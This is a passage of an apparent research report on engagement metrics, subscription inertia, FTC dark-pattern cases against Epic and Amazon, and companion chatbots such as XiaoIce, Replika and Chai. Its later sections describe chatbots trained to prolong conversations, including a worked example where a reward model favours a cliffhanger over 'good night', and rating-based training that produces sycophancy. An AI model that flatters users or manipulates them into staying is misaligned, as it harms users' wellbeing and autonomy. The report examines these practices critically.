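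### Leaving alone and leaving together

In the strictest tests, people stop using a platform altogether. For *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2020) ran such a test before the 2018 American midterm elections. They asked 2,844 Facebook users how much money they would want in exchange for four weeks without their accounts, then randomly chose some to leave and checked that they did. Those who left socialised more, watched more television alone, knew less about the news and were less politically polarised. Their wellbeing rose by 0.09 standard deviations, and afterwards they used Facebook less and wanted less money to give it up.

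That lower price matters because economists often measure a free product's value by how much people would have to be paid to give it up. Some participants may have found that they missed Facebook less than they expected, and others may have lost the habit. In either case, the price before the experiment probably overstated Facebook's value to them.

A larger pair of experiments before the 2020 election, with about 35,000 participants according to PetaPixel (2025), found smaller effects. In *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State*, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025) compared people who deactivated their accounts for six weeks with people who did so for only the first week. The six-week group scored better on a combined index of happiness, depression and anxiety, by 0.060 standard deviations for Facebook and 0.041 for Instagram. An improvement of 0.06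 would move a person from the 50th percentile to about the 52nd. The magazine Reason (2025) pointed out that the Instagram result is no longer statistically significant once the researchers adjust for the number of outcomes they tested.

The effects on some people may be larger than these averages. Exploratory analysis suggested that the gains came mainly from people over 35 on Facebook and women under 25 on Instagram. Wellbeing surveys also can't show what about the platform made people feel worse, and participants know they have left their accounts, which may affect their answers.

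All of these people left while their friends stayed. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, asked American college students what they would want for leaving TikTok or Instagram alone, and what they would want if everyone around them left too. A brief on an early version of *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* gives the averages:

| | TikTok | Instagram |
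|---|---|---|
| Payment wanted for leaving alone | $59 | $47 |
| Amount they would pay for everyone, including themselves, to leave | $28 | $10 |

Some of the $59 compensates users for being left out, a harm that exists only because other people use TikTok. The usual calculation would treat the full amount as a benefit that TikTok provides. When the researchers accounted for that harm in the early version, they found that 64% of TikTok users and 48% of Instagram users were worse off than if the platform did not exist. The newsletter article *I'll pay money to get rid of social media* gives 60% and 46% for a later version.

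This is a more serious problem for revealed preference than weak self-control is, because even a student with perfect self-control could use TikTok every day and still wish nobody had it. The results may not apply far beyond students, whose social lives are unusually concentrated. The answers also depend on how well students can imagine a college without TikTok, which few have experienced.

### The case for engagement data

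The same experiments also provide considerable support for engagement as a measure of what users want. If self-control problems cause 31% of use, people would still choose the other 69% with perfect self-control. Overall, Twitter users slightly preferred what its ranking chose. Facebook users wanted to be paid to leave. In Stanford Magazine's *What if you unfriended Facebook*, Gentzkow called social media a "double-edged sword" and said the researchers had wanted a fair account of what people valued. An average harm of 0.06 SD is hard to reconcile with the idea that people mostly spend hours a day on something bad for them.

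The alternatives to engagement also have practical weaknesses. A platform records almost everything its users do but gets survey answers from only a small share of them, so a company that relied only on ratings would have little data on most posts and most people. Milli and colleagues had to exclude participants who failed attention checks, and could not rule out that others tired of answering the same questions about twenty tweets.

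These are good reasons to believe that a heavily used product has some value, but weaker reasons to maximise its use. A company choosing between two versions of a product is judging the extra use that one of them brings, which may be worth much less than the average use. In the worked example, the 10 items the user wants bring a gain of 5, and the 4 that follow on impulse bring a loss of 4. The visit is still worthwhile overall, so the user comes back, and the company has no sign in its data that the last 4 items left the user worse off.

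Kleinberg and colleagues suggest using a small number of surveys to check the larger body of behavioural data. A company could see whether changes that raise use also raise satisfaction, or compare people's desired and actual time in the app. It should not aim only to minimise regretted time, because that would also be zero if people never opened the app.

### Ranking by other signals

Several recent experiments have changed how feeds rank posts. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested five alternative rankings on Facebook, X and Reddit for six months around the 2024 American election. The 9,386 participants installed a browser extension that reordered, replaced or added posts. One ranking favoured compassionate and well-reasoned posts and moved insults and outrage down. Another added news from 95 credible sources with varied politics.

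Taken together, the rankings reduced hostility between supporters of the two parties by 0.027 standard deviations. On a 100-point scale of how warmly people feel towards each party, the gap narrowed by 1.5 points. Active time fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit, but rose by 0.32 on X. In *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, the team says it does not know why. Stafford, in *Another algorithm is possible*, points out that engagement fell on two of the three platforms, which the optimistic title rather obscures. Stafford guesses that X had pushed its users so far towards outrage that they found a calmer feed a relief.

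The changes in time spent are small enough that a company could probably afford them. But people reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, mainly with the added news and with posts that challenged political stereotypes. A feed can therefore be better for public life without being what its users want, and a company that gives up engagement as a goal still has to decide which of the two to aim for.

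On the smaller network Bluesky, researchers could control the whole feed instead of altering a company's ranking from outside. Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026) reports that they randomly assigned 2,000 politically committed users to one of three feeds for eight weeks. The feed ranked by predicted engagement increased moral outrage and political content by about 37% before the 2024 election and nearly 80% after it, compared with a chronological feed. The third feed limited the reach of the most prolific posters and favoured constructive posts. Its users saw less toxic material than those with the engagement feed, and after the election they enjoyed Bluesky more.

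The engagement feed did not significantly change how much people posted, liked or shared. This may be because the researchers' ranking was weaker than a large company's, so the comparison is an imperfect guide to what Meta or X would lose by switching. It still shows that a feed can become angrier without making users noticeably more active.

### From feeds to conversations

The two-selves model applies to any series of items where a person can stop after each one, so it fits conversations with a companion as well as feeds. Each reply is an item, and moreishness is the chance that the person answers without considering whether to stop. As with a feed, a company that counts messages has difficulty telling a conversation the user wanted from one they struggled to end. Kleinberg and colleagues expect break reminders to help most where content is very moreish, and the reminders could work similarly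 in companion conversations.

Other parts of the model fit companions less well. It treats each item as independent of earlier ones, whereas a companion remembers its user and the attachment can grow. It also holds W, the value of the person's other activities, constant. Suppose somebody spends so many evenings with a companion that their friends stop calling, and W falls from 1 to 0.5. At the starting point in the table, the value of a visit then doubles from 5 to 10, although the conversation is no better and the rest of the person's life has got worse. Willingness to pay has the same defect, since a lonely person may want a large sum to give up a companion because they have so little else.

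The collective trap barely applies to companion apps. A student who leaves TikTok misses what everyone else is watching, but someone who deletes Replika doesn't miss anything their friends are doing. Apps where users share characters may create some of this pressure to stay, though probably much less. Companion apps also don't rank strangers' posts, so they don't promote the ones that provoke outrage or encourage publishers to write angrier ones.

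A companion company can, however, change the content itself. Kleinberg and colleagues compare a platform with a huge choice of posts to a party host who could engineer crisps to make guests eat as many as possible. A companion company is closer to that host than a company running a feed is, because its chatbot writes each reply for one person and its developers can train the chatbot on how people responded to earlier replies.

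Asking users to rate replies would not necessarily solve the problem, because ratings can reward sycophancy. The Twitter users in the audit similarly preferred tweets that did not criticize their own side. Less use would not always be better either. If Facebook can reduce loneliness even though strangers quarrel there, an attentive chatbot may too, and some people who wish they used one less could still feel worse without it.

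## Subscriptions, in-app sales and the FTC's dark-pattern cases, 2006 to 2026

The argument that subscriptions are safer than adverts for users of companion AI depends on people cancelling when a product stops being worth the money, and on companies letting them. The usual reasoning is that advertising makes companies compete for people's time, while a company that relies on its users' payments has to please them because they can cancel.

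### Paying without using

*Paying Not to Go to the Gym* (DellaVigna and Malmendier, 2006) found evidence against the first assumption in the contracts and visits of 7,752 members of three New England health clubs. Most chose a monthly contract that renewed automatically until they cancelled. At two of the clubs, the contract normally cost $85 a month, while a pass for ten visits cost $100. Members who paid more than $70 a month went 4.3 times a month on average, so each visit cost them over $17 instead of $10 with a pass. Over their membership they spent about $1,400, about $600 more than they needed to.

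Members were also slow to cancel. On average, 2.31 full months passed between a member's last visit and the end of the contract, although members could cancel in writing or in person at the club. People on monthly contracts were 17% more likely to stay beyond a year than people who had committed to a year at the start, even though monthly members paid extra for the freedom to leave. The likely reason is that monthly contracts renewed automatically, while annual contracts ended unless the member renewed them.

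DellaVigna and Malmendier think gym members were overconfident about how often they would exercise and how promptly they would cancel. Members predicted 9.5 visits a month, more than twice the actual average. Some may have chosen a flat fee to push themselves to go, but this wouldn't explain why they kept paying after they had stopped going. Most members didn't pay full price, because many employers subsidised their staff, so $600 was not a typical loss. Allcott and colleagues found that phone users predicted their own use to within about 4%, so people may misjudge their future use more for activities that take effort, like exercise, than for apps.

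Late cancellation also occurs outside gyms. Einav, Klopack and Mahoney (2025), in *Selling Subscriptions*, looked for it in ten large services, including entertainment and newspapers, using records from a payment card network. When a card expires or goes missing, the customer usually has to give each service the new card's details. A subscription that had been renewing automatically then ends unless the customer acts. If nearly all subscribers still wanted the service, few would leave at that point.

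About 2% of the original subscribers left in an ordinary month, compared with about 8% in each of two months around a card replacement. Spending on groceries and petrol on the same accounts recovered completely, which suggests that people had not simply switched to another card.

To estimate what this was worth to sellers, the researchers modelled subscribers whose liking for a service drifts from month to month. A fully attentive person cancels as soon as the service is worth less to them than its price. The subscribers in the model make an active choice only in some months, except when a new card forces one. The researchers could not name the services, so they used letters:

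| Service | Chance of an active choice each month | Average subscription | Average with full attention | Extra revenue from inattention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G (smallest effect) | 50% | 23.8 months | 20.4 months | 14% |
| B (largest effect) | 18% | 14.2 months | 3.9 months | 230% |
| Average of all ten | 18% | 34.0 months | 13.2 months | 87% |

The subscription lengths exclude people who would have stayed subscribed even with full attention. If a service earns 87% more than it would from attentive subscribers, about 47% of its revenue comes from inattention. Service B's subscribers were about as attentive as average. B gained so much from inattention because most of them had barely thought it worth the price when they signed up, and would soon have cancelled if they had been paying attention.

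The true figures may well be lower. The model counts people who leave as lost forever, though about a fifth of those who stopped for two months or more came back within the 25 months of data. It also holds the number of sign-ups fixed, but in a newspaper experiment that Einav and colleagues cite, people were less likely to subscribe if the subscription renewed automatically, so some of them foresee the problem. Card records also can't show whether people forgot to cancel or found it too much trouble. A second model, which assumes trouble is the only reason, gives 120% extra revenue instead of 87%, but the researchers think inattention probably matters more.

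In *Discussion*, a comment on the study, Strulov-Shlain agrees that much of the revenue comes from people who would rather not be customers, but finds it unclear how bad this is. The loss may be a few dollars a month for someone who hardly notices. The effect was larger among the small group who had used their card for a cash advance, an expensive way to borrow that researchers treat as a sign of limited financial knowledge.

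These results partly support the case for subscriptions. Someone who has forgotten a subscription keeps paying without using the product, so a companion company spends nothing on generating replies for them. The company has no reason to draw them back, and reminding them that they are paying might even lead them to cancel. But it does have a reason to keep them from thinking about the subscription, and a stronger reason to make cancelling difficult for those who do.

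### The FTC and dark patterns

The FTC's cases are the best evidence of how companies have acted on those incentives. Section 5 of the FTC Act bans unfair or deceptive practices in commerce. The FTC also enforces the Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act (ROSCA), which sets disclosure, consent and cancellation rules for companies that sell online through a *negative option*. *Explaining negative option billing* (Rijo, 2026) defines a negative option as any sales term that treats a customer's silence as consent to a charge. The most familiar example is a subscription that renews automatically.

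In September 2022, the FTC's commissioners voted 5–0 to release the staff report *Bringing Dark Patterns to Light*. Venable's *The FTC Brings More Light to Dark Patterns in New Staff Report* (2022) defines dark patterns as interface designs that manipulate people into decisions about purchases or personal data that they would not otherwise have made. Orrick's *FTC reports on use of "dark patterns"* (2022) lists the main tactics: disguising adverts as independent content, making it hard to cancel, burying important terms or fees, and tricking people into sharing data. According to Venable, the report stressed that these designs have a stronger effect when combined.

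Shops used such tricks long before the internet. The FTC pointed out that online companies can also test them and keep the most effective ones. A misleading payment screen may win an A/B test only because people misunderstood it.

### Epic Games and virtual currency

Epic Games makes the video game Fortnite and sells in-game items to its players. The FTC alleged that the game's button layout was so confusing and inconsistent that players could be charged after pressing a single button. It also alleged that Epic let children make purchases without a parent's consent and locked the accounts of customers who disputed charges with their card companies. Subscription Insider's *FTC Finalizes Order in $520M Settlement with Epic Games* reports that Epic received more than a million complaints about unauthorised charges.

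Epic settled in December 2022, and in March 2023 the FTC finalised an order requiring it to pay $245 million for refunds and prohibiting it from using dark patterns to charge people. The case rested on Section 5, according to the law firm Willkie. The FTC later reported that the first refunds came to more than $72 million.

Locking the accounts of players who contested charges probably deterred others from doing the same. A player who contested one charge could lose access to everything they had already bought, so players who had spent more risked losing more. The same threat could be worse in a companion app, where an account may hold years of conversation.

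The case also covered virtual currency, which all five companion apps in the audit by Rauh and colleagues use. Fortnite players buy V-Bucks with real money and spend them on outfits, battle passes (which unlock rewards as they play), llamas (containers of items) and other things. Wccftech's *Epic Games is Now Required to Pay $245 Million in FTC Order* reports that players could claim refunds if Epic had charged them V-Bucks between January 2017 and September 2022 for items they didn't want. An accidental payment in game money therefore counted as a real loss. But the allegations concerned charges that players had not agreed to, so the refunds did not address the problem of someone who knowingly buys V-Bucks every week and loses track of the total.

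### Joining and leaving Amazon Prime

Prime is Amazon's membership scheme, which combines fast delivery with films, music and other services. By 2023 it cost $14.99 a month or $139 a year, and the fees brought in $25 billion a year. The FTC's *Amended Complaint* (2023) alleges that Amazon signed up millions of people who did not know they were joining, and then made it hard for members to cancel.

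At the checkout, a large orange button labelled "Get FREE Two-Day Shipping" started a free trial of Amazon Prime, which became a paid membership unless the customer cancelled. To refuse, customers had to find a less noticeable link, in some versions worded "No thanks, I do not want fast, free shipping". The FTC calls this *confirmshaming*, which means using emotive wording to make people feel guilty about an option the company does not want them to choose.

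Joining took one or two clicks. From 2016 until about April 2023, leaving through Amazon's website took at least six, in a process that Amazon named Iliad, after Homer's epic about the Trojan War. The complaint describes these steps:

1. The customer opened the account menu and chose the eleventh link in its third column, which led to the Prime page.
2. They clicked "Manage Membership" and then "End Membership". This did not end the membership. It opened the first of three more pages.
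3. The first page invited them to look back at their "journey with Prime", showed which services they had used, and linked to films, music and deals. Clicking any of those links took them out of the process, as did "Remind Me Later" and "Keep My Benefits". To go on, they had to choose "Continue to Cancel".
4. The second page offered other payment plans and discounts, and warned of what they would lose. They had to choose "Continue to Cancel" again.
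5. The third page had five options: a reminder, keeping the membership, pausing it, ending it on the next renewal date, or ending it now. Only the last, at the bottom of the page, cancelled it immediately.

The cancellation process was eight pages long on a phone. Anyone who had joined through an Amazon television device had to use a computer or phone to cancel.

Cancellations fell by 14% after Amazon introduced Iliad, according to leaked documents cited by Vice, though other changes at the time might account for some of the drop. Amazon told Vice that the FTC's claims were false. According to the FTC, Amazon judged Iliad by how many cancellations it prevented, and some people who started the process but didn't finish it used no Prime services in the following thirty days. Their number is redacted in the public version of the complaint. These people had apparently not changed their minds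 about Prime, and Amazon's staff had found that some customers left the process early because they thought they had already cancelled.

### Clearer designs that Amazon reversed

The complaint also says that Amazon staff tested a clearer way to join in 2018, with a button that read "Start your 30-day FREE trial", a plain "No Thanks", and a price outside the small print. Subscriptions fell, and executives met to discuss how many sign-ups Amazon was willing to lose to prevent accidental ones. The Prime team then dropped the project. In 2019, a senior vice-president, Russell Grandinetti, told staff to improve the process "while not hurting signups".

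Amazon introduced some of the clearer designs anyway in September 2020. Subscriptions fell again, Prime looked likely to miss its financial goals, and executives reversed the changes in December. A 2021 memo advised against sudden improvements in clarity because of the "shock to business performance". In May 2021, Amazon decided to change both processes. The FTC had demanded information two months earlier, and European regulators were also applying pressure.

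The way Amazon measured its teams partly explains this. It judged the Prime team largely by the number of subscribers, and a separate design team partly by how many customer frustrations it removed. The design team could identify accidental sign-ups as a problem but had no authority over the checkout. Facebook's staff faced a similar difficulty when they proposed fixes that would lower the company's favoured metric.

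Some of the fall in sign-ups may have come from people Amazon had not tricked, since a visible price can also discourage those who would have joined knowingly and been glad they did. But Amazon's surveys recorded customers who cancelled because they had never meant to join, so executives knew that at least some of the extra subscribers had joined by accident.

According to the complaint, when designers asked Neil Lindsay, the executive then in charge of Prime, about dark patterns, he answered that people who joined unknowingly would discover what a great programme it was and stay. Amazon also encouraged these members to start using their benefits. An unused membership is profitable, but the customer may cancel after noticing the charge on a bank statement. Using the benefits gives the customer a reason to keep paying, so a subscription company may want to increase engagement among some of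 its inattentive customers.

### How far a settlement proves the pattern

In September 2025, Amazon agreed to pay $2.5 billion on the fourth day of a jury trial (Goodwin, 2025). According to the FTC, $1 billion was a penalty and $1.5 billion was for refunds to an estimated 35 million people. Amazon must also provide a clear button for declining Prime, disclose the price and renewal terms, and let people cancel by the method they used to join.

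Amazon admitted no wrongdoing, California Insider reports. It had argued that its designs met or exceeded industry standards and were clear to most customers, according to Fortune (2025). No jury decided the case. A company may settle to avoid the cost and publicity of a trial, or because it expects to lose. Goodwin's account suggests that Amazon had a real chance of losing, since the court had already rejected several of its defences, including the argument that the law was too vague.

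The internal documents are therefore better evidence than the payment. They record tests, dates and decisions from before the lawsuit, and they show the same conflict between clarity and subscriber numbers in four consecutive years. However, the FTC chose which passages to quote, and its lawyers wrote the filing to win the case. The published evidence against Epic is thinner, apart from the large number of customer complaints.

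Neither case can show how common such designs are, because the FTC presumably pursues the companies it considers the worst or the largest. The card records show inertia at all ten services but not whether any of them encouraged it by design, since even an honest newspaper will have subscribers who forget to cancel. It seems safe to conclude that many subscription businesses benefit from inertia and that at least one very large one deliberately protected it.

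The $2.5 billion penalty may not be much of a deterrent either. Del Rey (2025) argued in *Why Amazon actually got off easy* that the company had escaped lightly. Prime's subscription revenue is $25 billion a year, so the penalty equals about five weeks of it, and the Iliad process alone had lasted seven years.

### The click-to-cancel rule

In late 2024, the FTC adopted a general rule that would have spared it from fighting each case separately. The existing rule, from 1973, covers only a narrow kind of sale. Steptoe (2026) gives the example of product-of-the-month plans, in which a seller ships goods automatically and bills customers who do not refuse them in time. The new "click-to-cancel" rule would have covered all negative options, including automatic renewals and free trials that turn into paid subscriptions, and made cancelling easier.

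The Eighth Circuit, a federal appeals court, struck the rule down on procedural grounds in July 2025. The FTC had not adequately carried out a preliminary regulatory analysis, an early assessment of a proposed rule's costs, benefits and alternatives (Inside Privacy, 2026). The decision restored the 1973 version (Kelley Drye, *FTC Relaunches Negative Option Rulemaking with New Questions, New Branding*) but left the FTC free to try again.

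The FTC restarted its rulemaking on March 11, 2026, with an advance notice that invited comments until April 13. It offered no draft rule and asked whether a new one is necessary, Regulatory Oversight (2026) reports. Greenberg Traurig's *FTC Seeks Comment on Potential Updates to Negative Option Rule* (2026) quotes the FTC's head of consumer protection, Christopher Mufarrige, who said that negative option subscriptions can lower transaction costs and prevent interruptions in service. That is true, and few people would want to buy their newspaper again every month. An advance notice comes before even a proposed rule, so new federal requirements are probably some way off. Some local governments have already acted, including New York City, which adopted its own rules in July 2026, as Bode reports in *click to cancel*.

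The FTC needed only ROSCA for the Amazon case, which ended two months after the court's decision. A general rule might deter companies that the FTC will never have time to sue. But an easy cancel button mainly helps people who have already decided to leave. If Einav and colleagues are right about inattention, many others would go on paying. They estimate that requiring subscribers to actively choose whether to renew every six months would remove 45% of the extra revenue that sellers earn from inattention. They also suggest requiring this choice only when an account has gone unused for some time, which would spare satisfied customers the trouble but would also exempt companion users who cannot stay away from the app.

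### Money, time and attachment

The allegations against Epic and Amazon concern charges without consent, prices in small print and obstacles to cancelling or disputing a payment. As the FTC describes them, neither order restricts how long a product may try to hold someone's attention. The definition of dark patterns in the FTC's 2022 report covers decisions about purchases and personal data, but not about how long to keep using a product. Section 5 is broader, and "unfair" practices might in principle include a design that fosters attachment in order to exploit it. The FTC has since opened an inquiry into companion chatbots.

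Amazon's refunds depend on how little members used Prime. Retail Insight Network reports that eligible members get their fees back automatically, up to $51, if they used no more than three Prime benefits in a year, and that those who used up to ten can submit a claim. Low usage is a sensible way to identify people who didn't know they were members, because someone who never used Prime can hardly have benefited from it. The same test would work badly for companion AI, because a subscriber who talks to a companion for four hours a day and wishes they could stop would look like a very satisfied customer.

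Many paid products still encourage more use. Netflix automatically starts the next episode for paying subscribers, and the language-learning app Duolingo counts how many days in a row its subscribers have practised. Replika, which sells subscriptions, sends its users unprompted messages. These features can be welcome, and a streak may get someone through a Spanish course. But they suggest that companies still care how much time customers spend on a product after paying for it.

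Companion apps may also keep subscribers without any of the tricks in the Prime case. Suppose an app states its price clearly and lets people cancel with one click, but has spent months encouraging a user to believe that the companion would suffer without them. The user understands the charge and chooses to keep paying. A court would have to decide whether the app had treated that person unfairly, and the Epic and Amazon settlements offer little guidance.

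## The first companions trained for longer conversations, 2014 to 2023

Microsoft launched XiaoIce, a chatbot it called an AI companion, in China in May 2014, more than eight years before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Its designers wanted people to form long-term emotional connections with it, and they judged their success largely by how long conversations lasted. Microsoft was therefore already designing a companion for engagement when the software was still a mix of rules, search and small models.

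### XiaoIce and turns per session

Besides counting users, Zhou, Li and colleagues measured XiaoIce's success mainly by *conversation turns per session*, the average number of exchanges between the user and the chatbot in one sitting (*The Design and Implementation of XiaoIce, an Empathetic Social Chatbot*, 2018).

They treat a conversation as a sequence of decisions. At each turn, the software records what the user has said and how the user seems to feel, then picks a type of conversation, such as music chat or comforting, and a reply. The user's response provides a reward, and the cycle repeats until the session ends. The best choices lead to the highest expected number of turns, so a joke that finishes a subject may score lower than a question that opens another.

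The target guided the system's design more than its training. Much of the system ran on hand-written rules, and the paper leaves training all the parts towards a single reward to future work. But the target did influence how some parts were trained. The software that ranked possible replies learned from examples labelled 0 if the reply would probably end the conversation, 1 if it would keep it going, and 2 if it was empathetic and likely to drive the conversation forward. For comments on users' photos, the labels came automatically from how often people had written back.

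Another part of XiaoIce changed the subject when the user seemed bored, for instance after "OK" or "I see". In a month-long A/B test, it added half a turn per session to ordinary chat. In the paper's example, a user calls the conversation boring and says he is going to bed. XiaoIce brings up a song, and he stays to listen to it and talk about concerts.

The average conversation with Microsoft's chatbot XiaoIce rose from 5 turns per session in 2014 to 23 in 2016, and was still 23 in July 2018. By the XiaoIce team's own count, conversations between humans averaged 9 turns. The longest recorded session with XiaoIce lasted 7,151 turns over more than 29 hours.

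Zhou and colleagues argue that engagement over a long period shows emotional connection. A chatbot can gain an extra turn by asking "what do you mean?", but few people return to one that keeps doing so. The researchers therefore averaged session length over one to six months, so that such tricks would lower the system's score. They also added practical skills, such as weather reports, that shorten sessions but make the companion more useful and, in their view, strengthen the bond. An earlier account, *From Eliza to XiaoIce* (2018), states that long sessions "demonstrate the value of XiaoIce to users in their daily lives".

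Like the longer tests at Facebook, a long averaging period can show what drives people away but not what makes them dependent. The designers seem to have known this, and to have recognized that longer conversations were not always more valuable. They limited sessions to 30 minutes to protect users' health, and worried that people might become addicted to a personality more perfect than any human's.

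The XiaoIce developers' own data also give a reason to doubt their use of turns per session as a measure of emotional connection. When they tested the empathy module, which detects users' feelings and adapts replies to them, turns per session did not change significantly, although the number of users on the social network Weibo grew from 0.5 million to 5.1 million in three months.

Microsoft also used the relationship commercially. The Japanese version, Rinna, could send users a shop's coupons when a conversation revealed a need, and people took up these offers at a much higher rate than offers from coupon sites or advertising campaigns.

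### Replika's path to paid romance

Replika's founder, Eugenia Kuyda, had built unsuccessful chatbots that recommended restaurants and forecast the weather. Replika began after her best friend died and she used his text messages to make a chatbot she could talk to. "We wanted to build Her," she said in New York Magazine's *The Man of Your Dreams*, referring to the 2013 film in which a man falls in love with an AI assistant.

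Luka, her company, presented the app as a supportive friend and later charged for closer relationships. According to EncycloReader, which reproduces Wikipedia articles, the free version offers a "friend" while paid versions offer a "partner", "spouse", "sibling" or "mentor", and 60% of paying users said they had a romantic relationship with the chatbot. Subscribers could also use the app for erotic roleplay. Users who grew fond of the free friend therefore had a reason to pay, so Luka stood to gain from their attachment whether or not conversations got longer.

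Luka trained Replika partly on user ratings. Users can give each message a thumbs up or down, or mark it as loved, funny, meaningless or offensive. In *Creating a safe Replika experience*, the company says it uses these votes to fine-tune its language model. It also admits that the votes can produce sycophancy, because people upvote replies that agree with them.

The same post describes a question shown during some sessions, "How does this conversation make you feel?", which users can answer with happy, neutral or sad. The answers are a better indication of whether users benefit than a count of messages, though someone could enjoy every conversation and still be lonelier after a year.

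In February 2023, Luka tightened Replika's age checks and removed erotic roleplay for all users under pressure from Italy's data protection authority, which later fined the company. According to *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (2024), companions that had flirted the day before now answered "let's change the subject". The paper treats the removal as a natural experiment because it was sudden and users had not chosen it. About half of Replika's users were in romantic relationships with their companions at the time.

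Many users reacted as if they had lost a person. *Alignment Is Not Enough* (2026) describes reports of grief comparable to the end of a human relationship. It also cites the experiment's main measurement, a rise in posts about mental health on Replika's Reddit forum from 0.13% to 0.65% of the total. A fivefold rise immediately after an abrupt change is good evidence that the change caused distress. But more than 99% of posts were still about something else, and people who post on a fan forum are probably more attached than the average user. Some of the anger may also have come from subscribers who lost a feature they had paid for.

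Users were already becoming attached to companions in this period. *Alignment Is Not Enough* also cites an analysis of 582 Reddit posts from 2017 to 2021, which found patterns of emotional dependence resembling those in dysfunctional human relationships. Some people had told Replika secrets they had told nobody else.

The episode complicates the case against companies that cultivate attachment, because a company may harm attached users by stopping as well as by continuing as before. The immediate harm came from a safety restriction, not from an attempt to increase use. But the restriction hurt users because Luka had spent years encouraging and charging for relationships that it could alter overnight.

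### Chai's engagement reward model

Chai went further than Microsoft or Luka by training a model directly on whether people kept writing. Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) describe the method in unusual detail in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*. They consider engagement and entertainment the critical things to optimise in a social chatbot, and say that commercial companies often want to raise retention.

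*The Chai Platform's AI Safety Framework* (2023) describes how users on Chai build characters from keywords such as "bubbly" and other users choose one to talk to. The same chatbot can write the replies for many different characters. In 2023 this was GPT-J, a freely available language model that Chai had trained further on novels, because training it on ordinary dialogue made its replies bland.

To improve it, Chai needed examples of good and bad replies. Paying people to label millions of messages would have been expensive, so it took the labels from users' behaviour. It tried several kinds:

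- *Continuation.* A reply counts as engaging if the user goes on to send at least K more messages. If K is 2, the last two replies in every conversation count as failures and all earlier ones as successes.
- *No retry.* A reply counts as good unless the user presses the button that asks for a different one.
- *Stars.* Users rate a small sample of replies from one to four stars.

Chai then trained a reward model to predict the label from the reply and the conversation so far:

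**R(r) = P(reply r earns a good label | conversation so far)**

The chatbot writes N candidate replies, and the user sees only the one with the highest score:

**reply sent = the r, out of r₁ to r_N, for which R(r) is highest**

Chai used N = 4. The method filters the chatbot's replies without changing the chatbot. Suppose a user says they should go to bed because they have work at seven, and the chatbot produces the four candidates below. The scores are invented.

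| Candidate | Score if trained on continuation | Score if trained on continuation and no retry |
|---|---|---|
| "Good night, sleep well." | 0.30 | 0.29 |
| "What are you doing at work tomorrow?" | 0.72 | **0.69** |
| "Wait, there's something I never told you." | **0.85** | 0.64 |
| "The moon is a kind of bread." | 0.40 | 0.12 |

A reward model trained only on whether users continued the conversation would select the cliffhanger. One also trained on retries would select the question about work, because in this example some users dislike the cliffhanger and ask for another reply. Neither would select the nonsense about the moon or "good night". The rule does not take into account whether the user wanted to continue. The paper does not analyse which kinds of reply its reward models favoured, so this example shows only what the method could reward and is not evidence of what Chai's users received.

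### What Chai's tests found

Chai ran A/B tests on its live app. To measure conversation length, it randomly assigned new and existing users to a chatbot with or without a reward model and followed them for at least twelve hours. To measure retention, it used groups of at least 10,000 new users and followed them for thirty days. The most informative test compared different labels with a group that had no reward model:

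| Reward model predicts | Conversation length | Retries | Retention after 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| The conversation continues | +23.6% | −8.7% | +12.1% |
| The user does not retry | +3.6% | −7.9% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | −8.2% | +30.3% |

The retention figures have a margin of error of about 4.5 percentage points. They are all relative, so if 10% of the comparison group still used the app after a month, a 30% increase would mean 13%. Irvine and colleagues do not give the actual shares.

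The abstract claims that the approach lengthens conversations by up to 70%, "which translates to" a rise in retention of more than 30%. The body does not support that link. The reward model that lengthened conversations the most raised retention the least, and the group with the 30% gain had conversations only 17% longer. The 70% figure does not appear in the results, where the largest increase from adding a reward model is 51%, with four candidates. Choosing from sixteen candidates added about 14%, and the two increases combined would make roughly 70%, which may be where the number comes from. Some other results still have an "X" in place of a figure, so the paper was evidently published in a hurry.

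The researchers left conversations of more than 100 messages out of their averages, because a few enormous ones would make an average unstable. On one day in October 2022, half of all conversations on Chai had ten messages or fewer, but 1.2% had more than 500 and 0.1% more than 5,000. The limit is reasonable, but it means the tests can't show what the reward model did to the longest conversations, where compulsive use would be most likely to appear.

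Chai also did not measure loneliness, mood, sleep, time spent with other people, or whether users were glad to have stayed. It did not report how longer conversations affected its income either. But it limited non-subscribers to 70 messages a day, so a more engaging chatbot would bring more of them to that limit and closer to paying.

### What Chai and others have published since

A month later, Lu, Korshuk and colleagues (2023), in *Safer Conversational AI as a Source of User Delight*, tested whether moderation would drive Chai users away. Training the chatbot on all the corrections users had suggested raised 30-day retention by 27.6% over a basic model, and training it only on the safe ones raised it by 20.6%. Adding a safety filter to the model trained on all the corrections produced the largest gain, 34.5%. This is welcome evidence that some safety measures increase retention. But the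 researchers call the level of safety that produces the highest retention "optimal", which leaves no reason to make the chatbot any safer.

Chai also found a way to get more engagement for less money. In *Blending Is All You Need*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2024) generated each reply in a conversation with one of three small models, chosen at random. The mixture beat OpenAI's much larger GPT-3.5 on both retention and time spent, with about a twentieth of the computing per reply. The paper calls user engagement, which it measures by time, "the main objective function".

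In May 2023, according to Chai's timeline, the company began changing the chatbot itself through *reinforcement learning*, in which a model writes replies and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The stated purpose was to "decrease the probability a chat session ends". In November 2025 it began research on larger models with the goal of "increasing user revenue and screentime", and a month later it reported that a new model had raised both by 25%. These statements show Chai's intent more clearly than any outside analysis could, but the company is the only source for the size of the gains. On its research page, updated in 2026, Chai describes ten times as much computing for reinforcement learning and still refers to optimising for retention.

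The most detailed successor is Meta's *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026), which reports on fifteen versions of the model behind the user-made characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The stated goal was "improving user engagement breadth and depth". Breadth is roughly how regularly people use the characters, and depth is how much their users engage with them. In week-long A/B tests between July 2024 and April 2025, seven of eight new versions did better than the ones they replaced, by up to 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth.

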